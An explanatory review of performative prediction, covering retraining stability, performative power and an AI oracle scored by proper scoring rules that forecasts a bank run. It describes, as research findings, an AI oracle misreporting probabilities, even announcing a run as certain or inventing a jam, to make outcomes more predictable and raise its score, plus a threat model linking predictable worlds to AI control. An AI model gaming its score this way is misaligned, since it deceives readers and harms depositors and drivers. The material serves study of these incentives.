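A stable model θ\* minimizes the loss over θ when the data are held fixed at D(θ\*), so retraining it on its own data returns the same model. If the loss is squared error, a consistent forecast of the average gap is stable in this sense.

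### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β.

- The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one set into the other.
- The strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. When γ is high, the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from the best one, so a small change in the data cannot move the best model far.
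- The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit.

To see why the condition works, suppose two models differ by one unit. The data they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, the retrained models differ by at most βε/γ. If that number is below 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one.

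For a single forecast θ and squared error, (y − θ)², the loss has curvature 2. Its slope also changes by 2 when the outcome y moves by one unit, so γ/β = 1. If the forecast shifts only the mean outcome, ε is the absolute value of the response function's slope. The theorem then requires ε to be below 1, the same condition as on the two roads. In the lending example the response function's slope is 0.4, so retraining settles.

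Retraining may not converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails. With squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ, no forecast θ is stable when ε = 1, and the forecasts diverge when ε is larger. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail even if the model barely affects the data. Suppose the outcome y is εθ, the loss is yθ, and θ must lie between −1 and 1. The loss is then lowest at θ = −1 if y is positive and at θ = 1 if y is negative, so retraining alternates between the two however small ε is.

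Jumps in the response to predictions can also leave no stable model, as with drivers who ignore any gap under 3 minutes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, researchers found a jump in the graduation rate at that cutoff.

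Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among past models is still approximately stable, however people respond, if the models come from a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. With squared error, retraining on all past data meets this condition, but retraining on only the latest data may not. On the roads with the 3-minute threshold, a forecaster who published the average of all past gaps would stay close to 3. No fixed forecast would have done better on the gaps that occurred, but each morning's forecast would still be wrong, as with the random choice between 3 and 2.99.

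Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, penalises large predictions during training so that retraining can settle even when people respond strongly to them. A penalty of size δ divides each retrained forecast by 1 + δ, so retraining settles if the slope is below 1 + δ in size. With s = 40 and δ = 0.5, it settles on a forecast of 2.22 minutes, but the actual gap is then 3.33 minutes. The forecast identifies the slower road but understates the gap. Hardt accepts this limitation, which matters little to a platform that only needs to rank videos. A traffic forecaster would do better to average the old forecast with the outcome, which settles on the correct value of 2.73 minutes.

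The same paper covers language models trained partly on text that earlier versions wrote. If each round uses 90% text from the latest model and 10% fresh human text, the model's distance from the human text falls by a tenth each round and halves about every seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old text and adds new text in the same proportions, halving the distance eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the developer has already run. These results assume that the model reproduces the mix of its training data perfectly. Real models can lose rare material when they train on generated text, so the results do not rule out the "model collapse" that some researchers fear.

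### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit dataset from the data-science competition website Kaggle. They used records of 18,357 people, each with ten features, and about 45% of the people had defaulted. Simulated applicants could change three of the features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. Each applicant shifted each of these features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered their predicted risk. Their actual chance of default stayed the same.

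Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The theorem guaranteed convergence in only one of the tested settings, ε = 0.01. Another version adjusted the model by a single small step per round. None of its settings met the theoretical condition, but the model still converged when ε was small. The conditions are therefore stricter than this problem requires, although they cannot be loosened in general. The researchers chose ε and the rule by which applicants responded, so the simulation does not show how sensitive real borrowers are.

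### Why a stable model may not be the best one

Suppose s = 20 on the two roads, and the gap now varies from morning to morning. Road A is the less predictable of the two, so the gap varies more when more people drive on it. With x drivers on A, let the variance of the gap be 25 + 0.16(x − 500). The expected squared error of a forecast is this variance plus the squared difference between the forecast and the mean gap.

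| Forecast gap (min) | Drivers on A | Mean actual gap (min) | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 425 | 3.75 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| 4.375 | 412.5 | 3.375 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 400 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 6 | 380 | 2.4 | 12.96 | 5.8 | 18.76 |

The consistent forecast, 3.75 minutes, is stable, but a forecast of 4.375 minutes is optimal. The higher forecast overstates the mean gap by a minute, which adds 1 to the expected error, but it also moves enough drivers off A to cut the variance by 2.

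Retraining would not lead the forecaster to publish 4.375. On data collected while the forecaster publishes 3.75, a forecast of 4.375 appears to have an error of 13.39, compared with 13 for 3.75. If the forecaster published 4.375 anyway, retraining on the new data would change the forecast to 3.375, which would have an error of 11 on that data. Publishing 3.375 would send drivers back to A, and its error would then be 14.56.

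Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways to reduce performative risk: learning, which fits current data better, and steering, which changes the data. Raising the forecast from 3.75 to 4.375 increases the error on current data by 0.39, but the resulting change in traffic lowers the error by 1.39. Steering happens to shorten the average trip here because it moves more drivers off A. If B were instead the less predictable road by the same amount, the optimal forecast would be 3.125, which would leave more drivers on A and lengthen the average trip.

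When a model has little influence on the data, stable and optimal models are close to each other. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L bounds how fast the loss changes as a data point moves.

Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, find a similar bias for yes-or-no outcomes such as default. If the predicted probability is q and the true one is p, the expected squared error is

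(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term is highest when p is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. When predictions push outcomes in their own direction, as in lending, a model can therefore reduce its expected error by making outcomes more certain.

In the lending example, the optimal prediction is 0%. The bank then charges its lowest interest rate, and 6% of borrowers default. The expected error is 0.06, compared with 0.09 at the stable prediction of 10%. Now suppose a riskier group's default rate is 36% plus 0.4 times the prediction. The stable prediction is 60%, but the optimal one is 80%, which leads 68% to default. The optimal prediction lowers the expected error only from 0.24 to 0.232, and it causes eight more defaults per hundred borrowers.

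When a prediction makes the predicted outcome less likely, as in traffic, Tsoy and colleagues find that the optimal prediction is biased towards 50%. In their one-round comparison, a model that did not account for its own influence was even more biased and changed outcomes more. They also consider models updated so often that people react only after each prediction has been scored. This removes the incentive to bias a single prediction, but the incentive returns if the provider also cares about scores in later rounds.

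### Models that shape their own test data

A stable model can score well on new data because its predictions helped produce that data. Suppose the bank has two interest rates and charges the higher one to any group with a predicted default risk of 8% or more. Suppose also that 6% of borrowers default at the lower rate and 10% at the higher rate. A model that predicts either 6% or 10% is then stable. If an error in old records led the bank to predict 6% for one of two identical groups and 10% for the other, new data would match both predictions.

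King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that self-fulfilling predictions are a distinctive problem because they come true and so hide mistakes that a false prediction would reveal. They discuss software that predicts where crime will occur. Police send extra patrols to the predicted area and record more crime there, even if crime has not increased. The records then seem to support the prediction, and may lead the software to predict more crime in the same area.

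*Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "performative lock-in" for cases where measurement creates the reality being measured. The paper is about computer models linked to the systems they represent, and its main illustration is traffic navigation. Its more extreme cases are speculative, but the bank with two rates can get locked in without advanced technology.

That bank needs to know how many people in the 10% group would default at the lower rate. More data of the same kind would not help, but the bank can find out by offering the lower rate to some of that group. The theory has a similar gap. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues does not include the case where nobody deploys a model. The framework can compare one lending model with another, but it cannot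 define the effect of introducing a model in the first place.

### Measuring performative power

A forecaster whom nobody listens to cannot steer anything. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure how much a firm could change people's behaviour through its algorithms. For each action f open to the firm, let z(u) describe person u now, and z_f(u) describe that person if the firm took the action. With N people, performative power is

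P = the largest value, over all actions f, of (1/N) × Σ E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

In words, it is the average change per person under the action that changes people most.

On the two roads with s = 40, let the distance be 1 if a driver changes roads and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who may announce any gap between 0 and 6 minutes can make 240 of the 1,000 drivers change roads, so P is 0.24. If the forecaster may publish only consistent forecasts, P is about 0.11. Anyone measuring power therefore has to state which actions the measurement covers.

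A field trial of any one action gives a lower bound on P, because some other action may have a larger effect. Google's ten-city experiment changed the recommended route for under 2% of trips. If P counts changed routes, the experiment can show only that Google's P is at least some figure below 0.02. The real value is probably much higher, since the team deliberately kept its changes small. Traffic counts can also understate the effect, because drivers who respond in the opposite way partly cancel out the others.

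A search engine can run such a trial on randomly chosen users, because one person's clicks hardly affect another's over a short period. A traffic trial has to cover a whole area at once, as Google's did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a randomised search experiment that used a browser extension to rearrange results. Consistently moving the top result down reduced its clicks by up to 66%. Combining this with assumptions about how visitors reach a price-comparison site, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of such a site's traffic.

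A firm's power also limits what it can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that the optimal model's advantage over one trained on existing data is at most a constant times P, if the loss does not change too abruptly with the data. In their economic model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have no power, because users can leave. Navigation apps are not perfect substitutes, and drivers who use different apps share the same roads, so competition would probably reduce a provider's power without eliminating it.

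### Unknown responses and changing populations

A practical objection to the theory is that forecasters seldom know the distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this is a bigger problem for optimal models than for stable ones, because a company can check whether a model is stable by deploying it, collecting data and seeing whether retraining changes it. Checking that the model is optimal would require knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. A company that can simulate people's responses can compare models before deployment, as traffic engineers do, but the comparison is only as accurate as the simulation.

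Past data may not show the responses either. If a bank's model always gives the same prediction to applicants with the same features, the bank may not be able to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that randomising some predictions can solve this, provided the bank records what it predicted. Predictions with only a few discrete levels can also help, because very similar people may then receive different predictions.

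If the response is a straight line, two rounds of retraining are enough. Hardt shows that the slope equals the latest change in the forecast divided by the change before it. With s = 40, publishing the previous morning's gap gives forecasts of 6, −1.2 and 7.44. The changes are −7.2 and 8.64, so the slope is −1.2, and the stable forecast is

(−1.2 + 1.2 × 6)/(1 + 1.2) = 2.73.

The forecaster can therefore publish 2.73 on the fourth morning, instead of letting the swings grow.

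This shortcut is sensitive to noise. With s = 20, the forecasts are 6, 2.4 and 4.56, which gives the correct slope of −0.6. If chance added 2 minutes to the last gap, the estimated slope would be −1.16, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that retraining makes the swings grow. The estimated stable forecast would be 4.33 instead of 3.75. The method also assumes that the incident and the drivers' response stay the same from morning to morning.

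A deeper objection is that a model's effects on people can last after it is replaced. In the basic theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the population responds to each model as if it were the first. Drivers who have followed several bad forecasts may trust the next one less, and a borrower who has defaulted once may still be in financial trouble when the bank corrects its model.

Researchers have extended the theory to cover some of this. Hardt proves that if the response slope keeps changing but its size stays below a fixed limit less than 1, the starting model's influence still fades with retraining, although retraining may never settle on one model. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every model deployed so far. However, they compare the random mixture with other models on the data that actually occurred. Using a different model from the start might have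 produced different data and a lower loss.

The case for the optimal forecast on the two roads is weaker if drivers remember past forecasts. That forecast, 4.375 minutes, overstates the gap by a minute on average, but with a variance of 11, drivers would need around 40 mornings to distinguish this bias from chance. If they then subtracted a minute from every announcement, only 67.5 of them would leave A on average, and the expected squared error would rise to 14.36. The consistent forecast gives drivers no reason to adjust, so its expected squared error would stay at 13.

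## An AI oracle rewarded for accuracy forecasts a bank run

On the two roads, the forecaster with the lowest expected error published a gap of 4.375 minutes, which was an overstatement but made traffic more predictable. An AI oracle rewarded for accurate probabilities could also gain by skewing a forecast to make the outcome more predictable, in settings where more is at stake. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money.

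### How a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The simplest rule would give the oracle the probability it assigned to the outcome that happened. This encourages the oracle to exaggerate. If the true probability of a run is 30%, an oracle that reports 30% scores 0.58 on average (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while one that reports 0% scores 0.70.

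The quadratic rule, a version of one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, avoids this problem. If the oracle reports p, then

score = 1 − 2(p − y)²,

where y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. When the true probability is q, the expected score is

1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

As in the lending example, the first subtracted term penalizes error and the second penalizes unpredictability. If the forecast cannot affect q, the oracle can reduce only the first term, so it scores best by reporting q. In the example, an honest report of 30% scores 0.58 on average and a report of 0% scores 0.40.

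The rule is therefore strictly proper. So is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that happened. Developers train language models on a version of the logarithmic rule.

If the forecast does affect q, the best report has to trade the cost of error against the cost of unpredictability.

### The newspaper's forecast

In the example, a published forecast of p makes the probability of a run

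R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three forecasts are consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues made up this formula as an illustration and give no scores for it. Applying the quadratic rule produces these:

| Report | True probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (best report below 50%) | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% (consistent) | 10% | 0.820 |
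| 60% (consistent) | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% (consistent) | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% (best report overall) | 94.6% | 0.892 |

All three forecasts give readers a correct probability. The forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same score, although the bank will probably survive in one case and probably fail in the other. The forecast of 60% scores much lower because the outcome is harder to predict.

An oracle that maximised its expected score would announce that a run was certain rather than give any of the three reports. That announcement would make a run 94.6% likely, so it would be wrong by 5.4 percentage points. Few depositors would care about that error. They would care much more that the oracle could have reported 3.1%, leaving the bank with a 92% chance of avoiding a run, but reported 100% to gain 0.048 points in expected score.

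The logarithmic rule leads to a similar result, with a best report of about 97% and a true probability of about 94%. The report is closer to the truth because this rule gives an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who rules out something that then happens.

These calculations assume that the oracle knows the response function and chooses the report with the highest expected score. They don't show whether training would produce such a system. A model that developers simply retrained on the results of its own forecasts would settle at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above 60%. Treutlein and Hudson study training that leads to consistent forecasts in this way in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

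### Why extreme forecasts score better

An oracle that reports 90% scores 0.98 if there is a run and −0.62 if there isn't, so it scores 1.6 points more if the run happens. Suppose that raising its report to 91% raises the true probability to 90.6%. The inaccuracy lowers its expected score by less than 0.0001 points, while the more predictable outcome raises it by about 0.01.

The paper grew out of a 2022 post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, which compares the oracle to a trader. The trader owns many securities that each pay $1 if some event happens. If buying one more would make the event more likely, the trader may gain by buying it at a small loss, because the purchase raises the value of the others.

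The same stake explains why some consistent forecasts score better than others. A report of 60% scores 0.68 if there is a run and 0.28 if there isn't, so it averages 0.52 when the true probability is 60%. If the true probability were 90%, the same report would average 0.64, and an honest report of 90% would average 0.82. The post generalises this argument to every strictly proper scoring rule, showing that for any consistent forecast, either all higher consistent forecasts or all lower ones score better.

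If the scoring rule treats the two outcomes alike, as the quadratic rule does, the consistent forecast furthest from 50% scores best. Suppose the bank's consistent forecasts were 10% and 80%. The first would score 0.82 and the second 0.68, so the oracle would choose 10%, which would help the bank survive. If they were 20% and 90%, it would choose 90%, which would help cause the bank to fail.

A designer could try to correct this by adding a fixed bonus of 0.1 whenever the bank survives. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so the rule remains strictly proper. In the original example, the best report would then be about 3%, and the bank would probably survive. But the report would still understate the risk by 5 points, and the designer would have given the oracle a goal besides accuracy. Someone would also have to decide which outcome to reward for each new question.

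*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes how the preference for predictable outcomes could affect traffic. If jams on one highway are hard to predict, a forecaster can falsely announce a terrible jam there. All the drivers then take another road where traffic is easier to predict, and the forecaster scores well on that road. Nobody discovers that the announcement was false, because nobody used the first highway.

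The 2022 post describes a much larger danger than a bank run. It argues that in the most predictable worlds, humans are more likely to be dead or under the control of an AI. It acknowledges that a single forecast of one event could hardly bring that about, but suggests that an oracle's influence might build up over many forecasts. The bank example supports only the first step of this argument, that a reward for accuracy can also be a reward for predictability.

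### How inaccurate the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best report is almost never consistent, if the scoring rule and the response function are smooth enough. To see why, let G(p) be the expected score of an honest report when the true probability is p. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 100%, it satisfies

p − R(p) = R′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, R′ is the slope of the response function, G′ is the oracle's stake in the run, and G″ measures how heavily the rule penalises small errors. The error can be zero only if a small change in the forecast would not affect the outcome, or if the oracle has no stake in the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, the stake is zero only when the forecast is 50%. The proof treats the response function as a random draw from a smooth distribution, and there is zero chance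 of drawing one that meets either condition at a consistent forecast.

For the quadratic rule, the formula becomes

p − R(p) = R′(p) × (p − ½).

When the oracle reports 3.1%, the slope is about 0.11 and the distance from 50% is 46.9 points, which gives the 5.1-point error in the table. The formula doesn't apply at 100%, because the oracle would report a higher number if it could.

For any number of outcomes, the paper proves a limit on the error:

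‖p − R(p)‖ ≤ L_R × L_G/γ.

Here p and R(p) are lists of probabilities, and the left side is the straight-line distance between them. L_R is the most that the true probabilities can move per unit of change in the forecast, L_G is the steepest slope of G, and γ is the least curvature of G. If L_R is below 1, there is only one consistent forecast, and the best report's distance from it is at most the right side divided by 1 − L_R.

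With two outcomes and the quadratic rule, the error is at most half the slope of the response function, so a slope of 0.25 allows an error of up to 12.5 percentage points. Under the logarithmic rule, the limit is a little over a fifth of the slope, or between 5 and 6 points for the same slope.

Oesterheld and colleagues then simulated straight-line response functions to measure the size of the errors. With two outcomes and slopes up to 0.5, the largest errors reached the theoretical limit. At steeper slopes the largest errors were smaller, because the outcome followed the forecast more closely and the forecast could not fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

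For predictions with five possible outcomes, they drew 1,000 random response functions and found the best report for 948 before a time limit. The distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10, with a median of 0.076. A distance of 0.10 results, for example, if one probability is 7 points too high and another is 7 points too low. Errors were usually well below the theoretical limit, but they conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in this setting.

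The errors depended somewhat more on where the consistent forecast lay than on how strong the oracle's influence was. They tended to be larger when the consistent forecast was far from one that gave all five outcomes equal probability.

These figures are a poor guide to how inaccurate a real oracle would be. The published averages imply a typical L_R of about 0.56, so changing the forecast could shift the true probabilities by more than half the size of that change. Most forecasts probably have far less influence, and the possible error shrinks in proportion to their influence.

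### Rules that nearly repair the problem

The formula for the error suggests choosing a rule that makes G′/G″ small everywhere. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use the exponential rule G(p) = e^(Kp), which makes G′/G″ equal to 1/K. The error is then at most the steepest slope of the response function divided by K, so the designer can make it as small as they like by choosing a large enough K.

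In the bank example, the slope reaches about 1.25, so K = 25 guarantees an error of at most 5 points. But a small misreport then lowers the oracle's expected score about 485 million times as much when the true probability is 90% as when it is 10%. A system trained with such a rule might learn very little about forecasting low probabilities, since errors there would hardly affect its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with a tight guarantee of this kind, the penalty for a small misreport varies enormously with the true probability.

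The exponential rule also still rewards some consistent forecasts more than others. With K = 25, the best report in the bank example is about 94%, and the true probability of a run is then about 92.5%. If the designer reverses the rule to G(p) = e^(K(1 − p)), the best report is about 8% and the true probability is about 9%. The two rules are equally proper and both reports are nearly accurate, but the choice of rule determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

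With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given limit on its slope. When the oracle's influence is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. This severely limits the remedy, because many useful forecasts have more than two outcomes. For the bank, readers might want separate probabilities for no run, a run that ends in a rescue and a run that ends in failure.

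### Audits and scores that ignore unpredictability

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a penalty for misreporting. Suppose an event would have probability p if nobody saw a forecast, and a published forecast moves it a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. An auditor may catch a misreport, with a probability equal to the square of the misreport's size, and then imposes a penalty c. With a quadratic rule whose scores run from −1 to 0, the best report is

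p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α + 2c),

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and the denominator is positive. If p is 30% and α is 0.2, the best report without an audit is 23.3%. A penalty of 1, as large as the worst possible score, raises it to 27.5%, and a penalty of 10 raises it to 29.6%. Chan proves that no penalty makes 30% exactly the best report, whichever strictly proper rule the auditor combines it with. The same is true of every other p except 0, 50% and 100%.

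Chan also considers events where an extreme forecast pulls the probability back towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. In the numerical tests, the reports that score best are then too close to 50% instead of too far from it. But Chan counts only p as an honest report, and in this second model p describes what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Publishing p would usually make it false, so an oracle that passed Chan's audit could still mislead its readers.

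Chan proposes giving the oracle the same score whatever happens and relying entirely on the audit, like an employer who pays an expert a salary and fines them for misreporting. In the model, the oracle then does best by reporting honestly. Chan admits that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system. The auditor also needs to know roughly what the true probability was, and anyone who knew that would have less need for the oracle.

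Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing only the forecast's error, not the unpredictability of the outcome. This requires at least two outcomes for the same forecast. Suppose an oracle gives each of 100 similar banks a 30% chance of a run, and 40 of them have one. The squared difference between 30% and 40% is 0.01. Some of that difference is due to chance, so the scorer subtracts 0.4 × 0.6/99, or about 0.0024, which leaves a penalty of 0.0076. On average, this penalty equals the squared error in the forecast, so a consistent forecast has an expected penalty of zero.

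On this measure, the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% tie for best. The oracle would have no reason to misreport or to prefer a predictable outcome. It would also have no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank, so the designer would still need a way to choose among the three.

The adjustment for chance also assumes that the outcomes are independent. In practice, runs can spread from one bank to another, so 100 banks may not amount to 100 separate tests. The method cannot score a forecast about a unique event, because there is only one outcome.

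### When the oracle has less room to steer

An oracle has less choice if only one forecast is consistent. Suppose that forecast is 30% and the response function has a slope of 0.2. Under the quadratic rule, the best report is 23.3%, as in Chan's example without an audit, and the true probability is 28.7%. The report understates the true probability by more than 5 points, but moves that probability only 1.3 points from 30%. A commenter replying under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* agrees that such cases are probably safer.

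However, the post warns that a unique and safe consistent forecast would not be enough. If the response function is steep, another forecast can be nearly consistent and make the outcome much easier to predict. Suppose a run has a 20% probability after any forecast up to 20%, and each percentage point above that adds 0.97 points to the probability. The only consistent forecast is 20%, which scores 0.68. A forecast of 100% makes a run 97.6% likely and scores 0.952. Oesterheld and colleagues use a function of this shape to prove that the highest-scoring forecast can be almost 100 percentage points away from the only consistent one.

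People may also respond to a warning in ways that make it self-defeating. A central bank might lend to the troubled bank, or investors might buy its shares cheaply and supply new capital. Suppose these responses outweigh the withdrawals, so that the probability of a run is 60% minus half the forecast. The only consistent forecast is then 40%. Under the quadratic rule, the oracle scores best by reporting 42.5%, which lowers the true probability to 38.75%. The oracle still gains by misreporting, but here the misreport slightly helps the bank.

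It is hard to know in advance which response will dominate. Depositors can withdraw their money within hours, while a rescue may take days to arrange. A warning months ahead might therefore prevent the run it forecasts, but the same warning could cause a run if depositors were already nervous.

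## Whether training would lead an AI predictor to steer events

The bank-run calculations assumed an oracle that picks whichever report has the highest expected score. Whether training would produce such an oracle depends on which forecasts the training rewards and how the trained system behaves in situations its training did not cover.

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a start-up is building a machine to answer everyone's questions about the future, from the weather to politics. An intern objects that people will act on the answers. If the machine forecasts that stocks will rise, people will buy them and push prices up. Several different forecasts could therefore come true, and the machine will have to select one somehow. Training for accuracy might then favour forecasts that help to bring about what they predict.

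The story's mathematician doubts that training works this way. After each error, training changes the machine so that its answer would have been closer to what happened. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tries out answers and strengthens whatever led to high scores. An economist in the story compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit from events that others did not expect and so might gain by causing a surprise. If strategies inside the machine competed for credit like traders, they could make the world harder to predict. The story leaves open which of its characters, if any, is right.

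### A predictor that does not recognise itself

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) replied that a predictor need not know it is the one making the forecasts. Its model of the world may include a machine called Predict-O-Matic, but it could treat that machine like any other object. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how such a predictor could still go wrong.

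One commenter doubted that the predictor would stay ignorant of itself. The predictor would need one set of machinery to make forecasts and another to represent a machine that makes forecasts in the same way. Using one set for both would be simpler, and training tends to favour simple solutions. John_Maxwell answered that people have brains but don't know how brains work until they study them.

Another commenter traced the disagreement to the training data. If developers train the predictor on a fixed record of past events, its forecasts cannot change the outcomes it has to match. But if they have it forecast live events and train it on what happens next, it can do better by allowing for its own influence. John_Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, which was not the design the post was about.

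### Past outcomes and live outcomes

The bank example shows how much the data matter. Suppose a developer has a record of past banks, 10% of which suffered a run. The table compares the quadratic scores of three forecasts on that record with their expected scores if a newspaper publishes them.

| Forecast of a run | Average score on past banks | Expected score when published |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8200 | 0.8200 |
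| 9% | 0.8198 | 0.8260 |
| 3.1% | 0.8105 | 0.8439 |

The past banks had already failed or survived, so a forecast of 9% could not affect them and is just a slightly worse answer on the record. Publishing that forecast calms some depositors and lowers the probability of a run to 9.6%, which makes the outcome more predictable and raises the score.

Training on live data does not by itself reward a model for steering events. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast of 10%, and the developer then retrains the model by moving its forecast slightly towards each outcome. The large upward corrections after the few runs cancel the small downward corrections after the many survivals. The forecast stays at 10%, and nothing in the training shows that 9% would have scored better.

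Training can find the better score only if it compares the scores of different published forecasts. A developer who varied the forecasts slightly and reinforced the variations that scored well would move the model's forecast from 10% to 3.1%. From a starting forecast of 55%, this trial and error would raise the forecast to 100%, whereas retraining would lower it to 10%.

Developers may think they are training a model to make ordinary predictions when its answers actually affect the outcomes it is trained on. *Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical model trained to predict the images from a camera in an AI laboratory. If the researchers there also consult the model about research directions or hiring, its forecasts affect what the camera later records.

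### Self-fulfilling forecasts without a reward for influence

A predictor can drift towards a self-fulfilling forecast even if it assumes that its forecasts have no effect. A commenter under John_Maxwell's post gave an example with two possible outcomes, A and B. A happens 99% of the time when the predictor names A, and B always happens when it names B. The predictor names each outcome as often as it has seen that outcome occur, so it drifts towards naming B.

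If the predictor starts by naming A and B equally often, B happens 50.5% of the time, so the predictor names B slightly more often, which makes B more common still. In the long run it always names B. The speed of this drift depends on how the predictor weighs its data. If it learns only from the latest large batch, the share of A forecasts falls by 1% per batch and halves in about 69 batches. If it gives all past data equal weight, halving that share takes about 10³⁰ times as much data as it started with, so in practice the drift would hardly matter.

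John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a predictor that treats another predictor as always right. Suppose an important official is about to consult the trusted predictor and act on its answer. The first predictor builds a story of what will happen and revises it until it is plausible. Within the story, it changes the trusted predictor's forecast to match the later events, then changes the events to match how the official would react to the new forecast. The revisions can stop when the forecast and the events agree. The first predictor needs no knowledge of itself to do this. In a reply to a reader, John_Maxwell conceded that the process might get stuck, since fixing one mismatch can create another.

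The follow-up also considers a predictor that simulates itself, which contains another simulation, and so on, until the innermost one crashes. Each outer layer then forecasts the world that would follow from the forecast one layer further in. Something similar happens if people keep asking the same question and the predictor takes its last answer into account each time. Both processes are iteration, which can move away from a consistent forecast, as on the two roads when s is 40, although the post describes them as steps towards one.

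Even when these processes reach a consistent forecast, they do not favour the one with the highest score or the one that is best for the public.

### Four ways to favour forecasts for their effects

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) identifies four ways steering could arise even if developers never deliberately train a model through its effect on outcomes.

Before answering, a model might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, either because developers designed it to or because it learned to do so in training. If the comparison accounts for how people will react to each forecast, the model will select 3.1% over 10% for the bank without having published either.

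Selection could have the same effect without any planning by the model. Developers may keep whichever of several models performed best, and customers may leave less accurate forecasting companies. If the tests use live events, a model that happens to skew its forecasts in ways that improve its score is more likely to stay in use.

This pressure may be weak for rare events, because luck has a large effect on scores. A developer would need about 3,500 bank forecasts from each model to distinguish one that reports a 3.1% chance of a run from one that reports 10%, by two standard errors. A model that reports that a run is certain would stand out after about 340. A newspaper will never have that many comparable banks, but a service that forecasts traffic or clicks could collect enough data in a day.

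A model could also generalise from its training in an unintended way. A model that aims to report honest probabilities and one that aims for the highest score give the same answers about past events, so training scores cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ only after deployment, when the second model accounts for how people will act on its predictions.

The last possibility Hudson raises is that developers may build powerful models without gradient-based updating, the usual method, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. A method that judged whole models by their results on live events would act like the selection just described.

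### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether changing the training method could lead a system to steer events when the score stayed the same. They used very small learning systems so that they could tell what each had learned.

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error on the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Always predicting zero then gives an expected squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number gives about 1.25, because it adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the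 error of 1 on the first number at the next step.

Ordinary gradient descent almost never produced the distorted prediction, because each update only compared the prediction with the current numbers. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to make the distorted prediction had easier numbers to predict, so they scored better and were copied. In large populations, the distorted prediction often took over. Larger populations and more frequent copying made this more common.

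In another test, a learner chose at each step whether to cooperate or defect against its own previous choice. Defecting earned half a point more immediately, but cooperating earned a full point more at the next step. The researchers set the learner to value only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. Population-based training again led many learners to cooperate.

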